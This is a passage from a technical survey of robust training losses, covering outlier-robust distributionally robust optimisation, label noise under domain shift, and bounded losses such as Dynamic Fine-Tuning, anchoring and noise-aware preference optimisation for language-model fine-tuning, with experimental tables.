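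These results depended on a validation set with group labels, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose the parameters and the epoch. They tried several ways to choose them without group labels, but found none satisfactory. The choice of ε matters because worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose with ε up to 0.5% and then fell. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the images, so at ε = 1%, a value they used in several experiments, DORO sets aside more images than that group contains.

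The theory has a similar limit. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's average loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and (3σ/α)·√(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ bounds the root-mean-square loss. If the smallest group makes up α = 0.8% of the data and outliers make up ε = 0.5%, the second term is 27σ. But a group of that size cannot have an average loss above σ/√α, or about 11σ, so the guarantee adds nothing here. It can be informative only when outliers are less than about one ninth as common as the smallest group.

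### Outliers and small changes to the inputs

Other methods combine outlier removal with Wasserstein DRO, which trains a model to handle small changes in the inputs rather than groups becoming more common. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance between two data sets is the average distance that the points of one must move to turn it into the other. If 1% of the points must move by 1,000 and the rest stay in place, the distance is 10, so a few outliers can put contaminated data very far from the clean data.

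*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) leaves out the share ε of the data that would have to move furthest and measures the Wasserstein distance for the rest. It then minimises the worst-case loss over all distributions within distance ρ of the observed data that also satisfy an assumption about the clean data, such as a limit on variance in every direction. The extra loss caused by contamination and shift is at most proportional to ρ + √(dε), where d is the number of input dimensions. With ε = 5%, √(dε) is 0.22 for one dimension and 2.2 for 100. If the loss depends on only k combinations of the inputs, k replaces d in this bound.

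Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that a method for handling both outliers and distribution shift should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers. They show that the method of Nietert and colleagues fails the first condition, because as ρ approaches zero it becomes a variant of CVaR, which emphasises the examples with the highest losses. They also object that DORO's training algorithm is not guaranteed to come close to minimising its own objective.

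Li and colleagues handle the two problems separately. For linear models with absolute, Huber or logistic loss, the worst-case loss over small movements of the inputs equals the average loss plus ρ times the size of the weights, so training becomes an ordinary minimisation problem with no inner maximum. Each training step still needs an average of the inputs, each multiplied by a bounded slope, and corrupted examples can distort that average. They replace it with a robust estimate, which stays close to the average of the clean examples even if an adversary has replaced a share ε of the data.

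The error in the objective grows in proportion to √ε and, unlike the bound of Nietert and colleagues, does not grow with d. The proof assumes that the clean inputs have limited variance in every direction, which is the kind of structure that Chan and colleagues consider necessary. The result does not cover deep networks. It also does not protect a group that makes up less than ε of the data, because an adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the examples could delete the whole group.

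### Domain shift that looks like noise

In *Noise-Aware Generalization*, Wang and colleagues examined how often methods for noisy labels could confuse correctly labelled examples with mislabelled ones when the training data come from several domains. They rotated MNIST digits by 0°, 15°, 30° or 45°, treated each angle as a domain, and swapped 30% of the labels within easily confused pairs such as 1 and 7. For each combination of digit and angle, they averaged the network's internal features and measured how far the features of other images lay from that average. The distances for the same digit at a different angle overlapped with those for a different digit at the same angle.

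To test whether a method could discard the images in the overlap without affecting the classifier, Wang and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose decision boundary depends only on some of the training examples, called support vectors. More than 20% of the support vectors lay in the overlap, so discarding those images would move the boundary.

The overlap disappeared when the averages came only from images with a low loss early in training, as in DL4ND. On the rotated digits, DL4ND raised the share of correct training labels to 98.1%, versus 75.7% for a version that used all images for the averages and compared only within a domain. Accuracy on unseen angles rose from 87.9% to 97.8%. On TerraIncognita with 40% noise, 74.3% of the new labels were correct when comparing across domains and 64.3% when comparing within one.

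The next table shows OOD accuracy when DL4ND is combined with either of two domain generalisation methods, SAGM or ERM++. ERM++ is a strengthened form of ordinary training. DomainNet is a large collection of photographs, drawings and other pictures. In every data set except PACS, 40% of the labels are swapped between classes. The PACS labels contain only natural errors.

| Data set | SAGM | SAGM with DL4ND | ERM++ | ERM++ with DL4ND |
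|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.3% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| OfficeHome | 52.0% | 55.0% | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| TerraIncognita | 30.9% | 32.8% | 30.6% | 37.5% |
| DomainNet | 26.9% | 35.6% | 28.9% | 36.2% |

With 60% symmetric noise on OfficeHome, DL4ND raised out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by 9 to 12 points. It helped less reliably with less noise. On TerraIncognita with 20% noise, adding it to ERM++ lowered OOD accuracy from 45.0% to 43.2%.

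Wang and colleagues also tried to fix UNICON by making it relabel the same share of images in every domain. With SAGM and SWAD, this raised its OOD accuracy on VLCS to 86.8%, still slightly below the result without UNICON, while DL4ND reached 88.6%. Balancing the domains prevents UNICON from rejecting almost all of one domain, but it may still reject the unusual images within each. Discarding suspect images instead of relabelling them lowered DL4ND's accuracy on VLCS from 91.9% to 88.5% on familiar domains and from 88.6% to 87.2% on new ones.

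DL4ND requires a domain label for each training image. It also requires some low-loss images for every combination of class and domain, and a combination with very few images may have none.

### Flagging hard examples for review

A loss that ignores badly fitted examples is less risky if a person checks those examples afterwards. In *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) used blurry loss and piecewise-zero loss to find suspect labels for such checks. They split each data set into five parts and predicted the labels of each part with a network trained on the other four. They marked a label as suspect if the network gave it a low probability and gave another class a clearly higher one.

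The table shows the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that the method flags). The label noise is artificial and uniform.

| Data set and noise rate | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Generalized cross-entropy | Blurry loss | Piecewise-zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
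| CIFAR-10, 40% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The robust losses helped a lot at 40% noise, but at 10% noise on CIFAR-100, none did much better than cross-entropy. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.51 would mean that about half of the flagged labels were correct. Some of these apparent false alarms were real mistakes in the original data, and the score for piecewise-zero loss rose to 0.59 on test images from which people had removed known errors. Even so, many of the flagged examples must have been hard but correct, and dropping all flagged examples from training would have removed them along with the errors.

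The best cutoff for piecewise-zero loss on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.04 at 10% noise to 0.06 at 20% and 0.10 at 40%. The rare group in the earlier example, with p = 0.05, would still influence training at the first cutoff but not at the other two. Pellegrino and colleagues tuned the cutoff for the best score but used recommended settings for the competing losses, so the small advantages over generalized cross-entropy may come from tuning. They first trained with cross-entropy for one epoch, as is usual with piecewise-zero loss.

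Using information from all of training can help more than changing the loss. The area under the margin (AUM) is the logit of the recorded label minus the highest other logit, averaged over training. On CIFAR-100 with 10% noise and cross-entropy, flagging labels by AUM gave a score of 0.75 instead of 0.50, although the network and the length of training also differed. Replacing cross-entropy with piecewise-zero loss raised the AUM score to 0.88, but at 40% noise piecewise-zero loss scored 0.89 and cross-entropy 0.92.

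### Choosing a combination

Hanselle and colleagues treat the choice between optimism and pessimism as one of several settings to tune. Other settings include how far the data may shift and whether possible shifts are defined around the original training set or an augmented version. They compared single methods and combinations in two experiments. In one, they trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and tested on CIFAR-10-C. In the other, they used HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They trained a model to predict which answer people found more helpful and tested it on choices about which answer was less harmful.

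Reweighting examples by their loss barely helped on either data set. On CIFAR-10-C, the best single method was Wasserstein DRO, which changes each training image slightly in the direction that raises the loss. It lowered the error from 25.1% to 16.7% when Hanselle and colleagues chose its settings on other kinds of corruption. The best combination of methods lowered the error to 14.8%, and combining more than three brought no further gain.

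Most of the benefit depended on having shifted data for validation. When Hanselle and colleagues chose among the single methods by accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the error on corrupted images was 24.4%. Wasserstein DRO, tuned on the same ordinary images, would have given 19.5%. On HH-RLHF, validating on the helpfulness data led to an error of 48.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another candidate method, adding small random changes to the inputs, gave 38.8%.

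## Bounded losses in language-model fine-tuning

A network trained with absolute error learns slowly when it gives every correct label a low probability, as a new image classifier with many classes does. A pretrained language model already gives many of its fine-tuning targets a high probability, so absolute error can work much better for fine-tuning. On short mathematical solutions it has beaten cross-entropy by more than ten percentage points, but it often does worse when the solutions are long or the material is unfamiliar.

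### Next-token training and Dynamic Fine-Tuning

A language model represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on prompts paired with reference responses, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. The usual loss for one response is Σ −log p_t, where p_t is the probability of the t-th reference token, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. Each reference token is therefore a classification example with tens of thousands of classes.

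A reference token can be correct even when the model assigns it a low probability. For example, a solution may continue with "thus" where the model assigns most of the probability to "so", though either word would be correct. Cross-entropy still gives such a token almost the maximum gradient weight.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability:

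−Σ sg(p_t) log p_t.

The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds p_t constant when the training program computes the gradient. The slope of −log p is −1/p, and multiplying it by p gives −1, which is the slope of −p. DFT therefore has the same gradient as the loss −p, which is the absolute error, 1 − p, minus 1.

The stop-gradient is essential because without it the loss would be −p log p (blurry loss with γ = 1), and training would lower p whenever p is below 0.37.

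Wu and colleagues derive DFT from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own responses and learns from a reward. They rewrite the fine-tuning gradient as if the model had sampled the response and received a reward only for reproducing the reference exactly. This gives each success a weight of one divided by its probability, so a token with p = 0.01 gets a weight of 100. They attribute unstable training and poor generalisation to this weight, and multiplying by p cancels it. They apply the correction to each token separately because the probability of a whole response is tiny, about 10⁻⁹⁷ for 1,000 tokens with p = 0.8 each.

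They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and tested them on five sets of competition and textbook problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of mathematics, averaged 21.3% accuracy before fine-tuning, 23.6% after fine-tuning with cross-entropy and 37.2% after fine-tuning with DFT. DFT also gave a higher average than cross-entropy for the other four models.

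### The model-capability continuum

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests when this change of loss helps. It uses the family (1 − p^α)/α, which is generalized cross-entropy with α in place of q, and also allows α above 1. Most of its experiments compare cross-entropy with absolute error (α = 1).

They chose three subjects that pretraining covers to different degrees: mathematics, medical questions, and puzzles in an unusual text font that they believed to be absent from the pretraining data. They measured a model's prior knowledge of a subject as the average probability it gave to the reference tokens before fine-tuning. The table shows two of the four models they tested on each subject. The puzzle scores count only exact answers.

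| Subject | Average starting p, all four models | Model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76–0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics | 0.76–0.81 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine | 0.50–0.59 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Medicine | 0.50–0.59 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
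| Puzzles | 0.01–0.07 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Puzzles | 0.01–0.07 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |

Absolute error clearly outperformed cross-entropy in mathematics, the two losses were within two points of each other in medicine, and only cross-entropy solved any puzzles. Li and colleagues call this pattern the model-capability continuum. It also held in two other subjects. A model pretrained on code did better on programming tasks with absolute error (77.8% against 74.7%), while cross-entropy did better for instructions in languages with little training data.

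As the exponent α increased, accuracy in mathematics rose until α was about 1 and then stayed roughly level up to 10. But accuracy on the puzzles was highest at 0.1, the smallest value tested, and fell quickly as α approached 1.

Low-probability tokens caused most of the difference in mathematics. Applying cross-entropy only to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 38.2%, slightly higher than its score with absolute error. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the 10% of tokens with the lowest starting probabilities caused most of the harm from ordinary cross-entropy.

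Li and colleagues also compared models of three sizes after training on general instructions. An automatic judge preferred the answers of the model trained with absolute error in 41% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues attribute the trend to the larger models being stronger before fine-tuning. However, the learning rate was 50 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the batch size differed too, so model size may not be the only cause.

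### Why a strong starting model reduces underfitting

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, of which the model gives 900 a probability of 0.9 and 100 a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 0.81, as for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Under cross-entropy, the likely tokens have a total gradient weight of 90 and the unlikely ones 99. Under absolute error, these totals fall to 81 and 1. The model loses little by nearly ignoring the unlikely tokens if they are mostly arbitrary choices of wording.

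On unfamiliar puzzles, a language model starts out more like an untrained classifier, giving most of the correct tokens a low probability. Suppose it gives 990 puzzle tokens a probability of 0.001 each and ten standard formatting tokens a probability of 0.5 each. The formatting tokens then supply 0.5% of the total gradient weight under cross-entropy and 72% under absolute error. With absolute error, the model could therefore learn to format its answers without learning to solve the puzzles.

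Training accuracy supports this explanation. After training on the puzzles, the model gave the reference tokens a lower average probability with absolute error than with cross-entropy, even though minimizing absolute error means maximizing that average. The model trained with absolute error had clearly underfit.

Li and colleagues also prove a simplified version of the reversal, which compares how quickly the two losses improve a model at the first instant of fine-tuning. Under their assumptions, absolute error improves the model at least as fast as cross-entropy if the model already gives the correct and recorded tokens high probabilities, and cross-entropy is at least as fast if the model gives every token the same probability. The theorem does not cover later training, when the model's probabilities have changed.

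### Long solutions and difficult problems

Which loss works better depends on more than the model's familiarity with the subject. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, kept the subject fixed at mathematics and varied the complexity of the reference solutions. The simple solutions averaged 426 tokens. The medium ones, from Qwen3-4B in its ordinary mode, averaged 1,337. The complex ones, also from Qwen3-4B, averaged 9,062 and contained explicit reasoning, with false starts and corrections introduced by words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests after fine-tuning with cross-entropy (CE) and absolute error (AE).

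| Model | Simple: CE | Simple: AE | Medium: CE | Medium: AE | Complex: CE | Complex: AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8% | 37.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3% | 43.0% | 47.5% | 48.4% | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 33.9% | 39.2% | 39.6% | 46.4% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 21.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 30.3% | 23.3% |

Compared with cross-entropy, absolute error raised scores by 8 to 15 points when models were trained on simple solutions, barely raised them with medium solutions, and lowered them by 5 to 29 points with complex ones. Every model did best with complex solutions and cross-entropy. Even medium solutions with cross-entropy beat simple ones with absolute error, so better training data helped more than a better loss. Yu and colleagues used the same learning rate for both losses, and tuning it separately for each might narrow some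 of the gaps.

They suggest that long reasoning contains many unlikely but important tokens, such as the word that starts a correction or the marker that ends the response. Absolute error gives these tokens little weight, so the model may not learn when to change direction or stop. After training on complex solutions with absolute error, Qwen2.5-7B generated 29,000 tokens per answer on average, compared with 14,000 under cross-entropy, and Llama-3.1-8B generated 21,000 compared with 13,000. These lengths fit the explanation, but the other two models generated shorter answers with absolute error than with cross-entropy. Qwen3-4B, for example, generated 6,000 tokens instead of 12,000. It may have underfit in a different way, by not learning the long style of reasoning at all.

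The same experiments show that absolute error is useful here for reasons other than resistance to wrong answers. Yu and colleagues trained four models on medium-length solutions with correct final answers, and then on solutions to the same problems with incorrect final answers. On average, the incorrect solutions lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with cross-entropy and 0.8 points with absolute error. Most of the incorrect solutions came from a competent model and contained only local errors, so most of their tokens were still good examples of reasoning. A solution with a wrong answer is therefore very different from a mislabeled image, whose label is the only target.

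The amount of data matters too. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied artificial arithmetic problems whose difficulty is the number of operations needed to solve them. They trained a small model on problems with two to eight operations, fine-tuned it on problems of a single difficulty, and tested it on problems with two to twenty operations.

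With cross-entropy, training on easy problems improved performance on easy test problems but worsened it on hard ones. Liu and colleagues call this drop in performance under a shift in difficulty the extrapolation gap. Training on a few very hard problems lowered performance at every difficulty because the model did not generalise even to new problems like those in its training set, a failure they call the generalisation gap. The best training difficulty increased as the training set grew.

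DFT was less sensitive to difficulty. It could beat cross-entropy when the problems were too hard for the amount of data available, but it stopped improving sooner, and cross-entropy overtook it once there was enough data. Liu and colleagues explain both results by the small weight DFT gives to unlikely tokens, which reduces overfitting but also limits how well the model can fit complex solutions. The test used one small model and artificial problems, so the amount of data cross-entropy needs to overtake DFT could be very different in other settings.

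Their theory gives little reason to expect a robust loss to help with the shift itself. It bounds the average test loss, with high probability, by

training loss + C√[(D + log terms)/(2n − 1)] + C·TV,

where n is the number of training examples and C the largest possible loss. D measures how far fine-tuning moves the distribution of the model's parameters from where pretraining left it, and TV measures how much the training and test problems differ. A loss that moves the parameters less can reduce the second term. The third term does not depend on the trained model at all. The bound also requires a bounded loss, which ordinary cross-entropy is not.

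### Sharper next-token distributions

The expected value of absolute error is lowest for a one-hot prediction, which is a drawback when several continuations are acceptable. In *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how DFT approaches that prediction. If each round of training fully minimised the loss with the weights held fixed, the model's new probabilities would be proportional to its old probabilities multiplied by those in the data. After k rounds they would be proportional to

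p₀ · (p_data)^k,

where p₀ is the original model's probability for a token and p_data is the token's frequency in the data after the same text.

Suppose that 60% of solutions continue with "so" and 40% with "thus", and that the original model gives both the same probability. After one round, the model gives "so" a probability of 0.60. This rises to 0.88 after five rounds and 0.98 after ten. With cross-entropy, it would stay at 0.60. Real training takes many small steps that do not reach each round's minimum, so it need not follow this path exactly. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, DFT quickly concentrated the probability on the top token and moved the model further from its original predictions than cross-entropy did.

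A sharper distribution reduces the variety of a model's answers. Hu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem and measured average accuracy and Pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the eight. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT gave higher average accuracy than cross-entropy (35.9% against 33.9%) but lower Pass@8 (49.8% against 57.5%). The original model had a Pass@8 of 61.1%. With Qwen3-8B, however, DFT beat cross-entropy on both measures. Variety matters if reinforcement learning follows, because a model can learn from a reward for correct answers only if it sometimes produces correct answers.

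Sharpening may also account for part of the large gains in mathematics. Li and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, so the model picked each token with exactly the probability it had assigned. A sharper distribution leads to fewer mistakes in sampling, even if the model has learned no more mathematics. Even rare mistakes add up over a long solution. If each of 500 tokens has a 0.2% chance of ruining the answer, the solution avoids all such mistakes 37% of the time, and halving that chance raises the figure to 61%.

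Hu and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature than Li and colleagues and excluded the least likely tokens. With these settings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 33.7% before fine-tuning, compared with 20.2% in Li and colleagues' tests. The advantage of DFT over cross-entropy was 2 points instead of 14. The two groups also used different amounts of training data and different learning rates, so the sampling method may not explain the whole difference.

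One remedy is to compute the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss −Σ p₀ log p, where p₀ is the frozen model's probability for the token. The prediction p that minimizes this loss is proportional to p₀ times p_data. In the earlier example, it is 0.60 for "so" and 0.40 for "thus", however long training continues. The loss is not bounded, but a token that was very unlikely under the original model always has a small weight.

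Wang and colleagues found that DFT reinforces the model's initial preferences. In their experiment on medical questions, tokens that started with a high probability rose towards 1, and those that started lowest fell towards 0. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, weighting tokens by the probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model, instead of those of the current model, raised Pass@16 (the same measure with sixteen answers) by 14.8 points. Weights from a copy that had already trained on 2,000 examples worked much less well.

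Hu and colleagues also give the frozen copy the correct final answer, so that tokens leading towards it get more weight. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy to 42.7% and Pass@8 to 64.7%, compared with 38.7% and 59.8% for Wang and colleagues' simpler method in the same tests. With Qwen3-8B, the simpler method was slightly better on both measures.

### Tests outside the trained subject

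Most of these results come from tests on the same subject as the training data, so they are weak evidence about how a model behaves under a larger distribution shift. Yu and colleagues also took models trained on medium-length mathematical solutions and tested them on general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B: original | Cross-entropy | Absolute error | Qwen3-4B: original | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
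|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.9% | 26.5% | 30.7% | 19.1% | 42.8% | 44.1% |
| General knowledge | 28.1% | 35.3% | 34.9% | 46.1% | 52.9% | 54.3% |
| Science | 14.4% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 29.6% | 34.3% |
| Programming | 8.9% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 19.8% | 29.4% | 24.8% |
| Average of the last three | 17.1% | 23.5% | 20.0% | 27.4% | 37.3% | 37.8% |

Fine-tuning on mathematics with absolute error instead of cross-entropy raised the smaller model's accuracy in that subject by 4 points, but lowered its average on the other subjects by 3.5 points. For the larger model, the two losses gave almost equal averages on the other subjects. An advantage on mathematics therefore did not reliably carry over to other subjects.

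The science scores are hard to interpret. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and the smaller model scored below that even after fine-tuning. Many of its responses probably contained no usable answer, in which case the score partly measures formatting. The programming scores are more informative, and absolute error did worse by almost 5 points with both models. On a newer version of the programming test, however, the average over four models was 16.6% with cross-entropy and 16.0% with absolute error, a difference too small to show that absolute error is generally worse.

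### Forgetting and anchoring

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A loss that gives little weight to unlikely tokens might prevent this by avoiding large changes, but the results are mixed. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 19,000 mathematics problems with solutions from a much larger model. They then tested general knowledge, instruction following and the interpretation of Chinese pronouns. Each cell gives the average mathematics score, followed by the average on these general tests.

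| Method | Qwen3-4B | GLM4-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3%, 81.1% | 34.5%, 76.6% | 43.8%, 84.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 69.4%, 76.5% | 40.1%, 70.6% | 66.5%, 81.6% |
| Cross-entropy with anchoring | 69.0%, 79.6% | 36.7%, 70.5% | 53.6%, 80.9% |
| DFT | 63.5%, 78.1% | 36.4%, 68.2% | 55.3%, 80.7% |
| Entropy-adaptive | 69.3%, 80.1% | 39.4%, 72.7% | 65.5%, 83.7% |

DFT caused less forgetting than cross-entropy with Qwen3-4B but more with the other two models. It also scored 4 to 11 points lower on mathematics with all three, even though these models had already learned a lot of mathematics. The larger model's solutions may have contained more steps to which the smaller models gave low probability, as in Yu and colleagues' complex data.

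Diao and colleagues attribute forgetting to "confident conflicts", where the model assigns high probability to one token but the reference has another. In their example, the model predicts "ball" where the reference has "truncated icosahedron". Forgetting almost disappeared when they ignored tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability.

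The entropy-adaptive loss multiplies −log p by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, divided by the maximum possible value, ln 20. If the reference token has a probability of 0.05 and the other 19 tokens have the same probability, the multiplier is 1. If a single other token has the remaining 0.95, the multiplier is about 0.07. DFT would multiply the loss by 0.05 in both cases, as the entropy provides information that no function of p alone can. The entropy-adaptive loss caused the least forgetting in all three models, and their mathematics scores stayed within about a point of those from cross-entropy. However, it gives little weight to a correct reference token that contradicts a confident mistake, and fine-tuning is sometimes meant to correct such mistakes.

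Anchoring limits forgetting more directly by penalising a model for moving away from its original predictions. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add such a penalty to DFT:

DFT loss + λ Σ_v p₀(v) log(p₀(v)/p(v)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary at each position, p₀(v) is the original model's probability for token v, and λ is 0.05. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. It grows without limit if the model's probability for a token approaches zero while the original model still considers that token plausible. It therefore counteracts the sharpening that DFT causes.

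The table gives average accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

| Subject and training examples | Original model | Cross-entropy | DFT | Anchored DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 10,000 | 31.4% | 33.4% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
| Medicine, 30,000 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 33.1% | 42.0% |
| Medicine, 100,000 | 31.4% | 35.7% | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| Mathematics, 10,000 | 12.6% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 28.8% |
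| Mathematics, 30,000 | 12.6% | 19.9% | 27.7% | 27.2% |
| Mathematics, 100,000 | 12.6% | 19.2% | 26.0% | 30.5% |

With 10,000 medical examples, DFT made the model worse than before fine-tuning, and anchoring turned this decline into a gain of more than 10 points. The benefit in mathematics was smaller, and with 30,000 examples anchoring slightly lowered accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, anchoring also raised DFT's average accuracy only modestly, by 0.6 points. However, it raised Pass@8 from 49.8% to 56.0%, so it restored much of the lost variety.

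The penalty alone is not enough. When Zhu and colleagues added it to ordinary cross-entropy, medical accuracy was lower than with cross-entropy alone at every data size. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, anchoring cross-entropy reduced forgetting in only one of the three models, and it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's mathematics score by 13 points. Diao and colleagues did not test anchored DFT, and Zhu and colleagues tested it only on the subjects they trained on, so it is unclear how well it preserves unrelated abilities.

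### Noisy preference labels

Developers also fine-tune models on pairs of responses, one of which a person or a program has marked as better. These labels can be wrong in the classical sense, because the marked response may actually be the worse one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses cross-entropy for two classes. Its loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability that the marked response is better. The margin m is

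m = β[log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l))],

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, π the current model's probability for a response, π₀ the original model's, and β a constant.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, replaced this loss with generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − σ(m)^q)/q.

At q = 1 the loss is the absolute error, 1 − σ(m), which is symmetric because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1. Slow learning is less of a problem here than in classification with many classes. If training starts from the original model, every pair begins with a margin of 0 and a probability of 0.5, where absolute error has its largest gradient weight. If the model later disagrees strongly with a label, so that m = −3, the weight is 0.95 under DPO and 0.045 at q = 1.

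Zhang and colleagues used the loss to make models that answer questions about images rely less on a single source of information. They created the rejected responses automatically by hiding either the image or the text from the model. Some of these responses were good anyway, so their labels were wrong. The researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand and found that the wrong labels tended to have smaller margins, so their method raises q when the average margin in a batch is small. Together, the new data and loss improved two measures of bias by about 19.5% and 18.6% compared with DPO on the original data, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.
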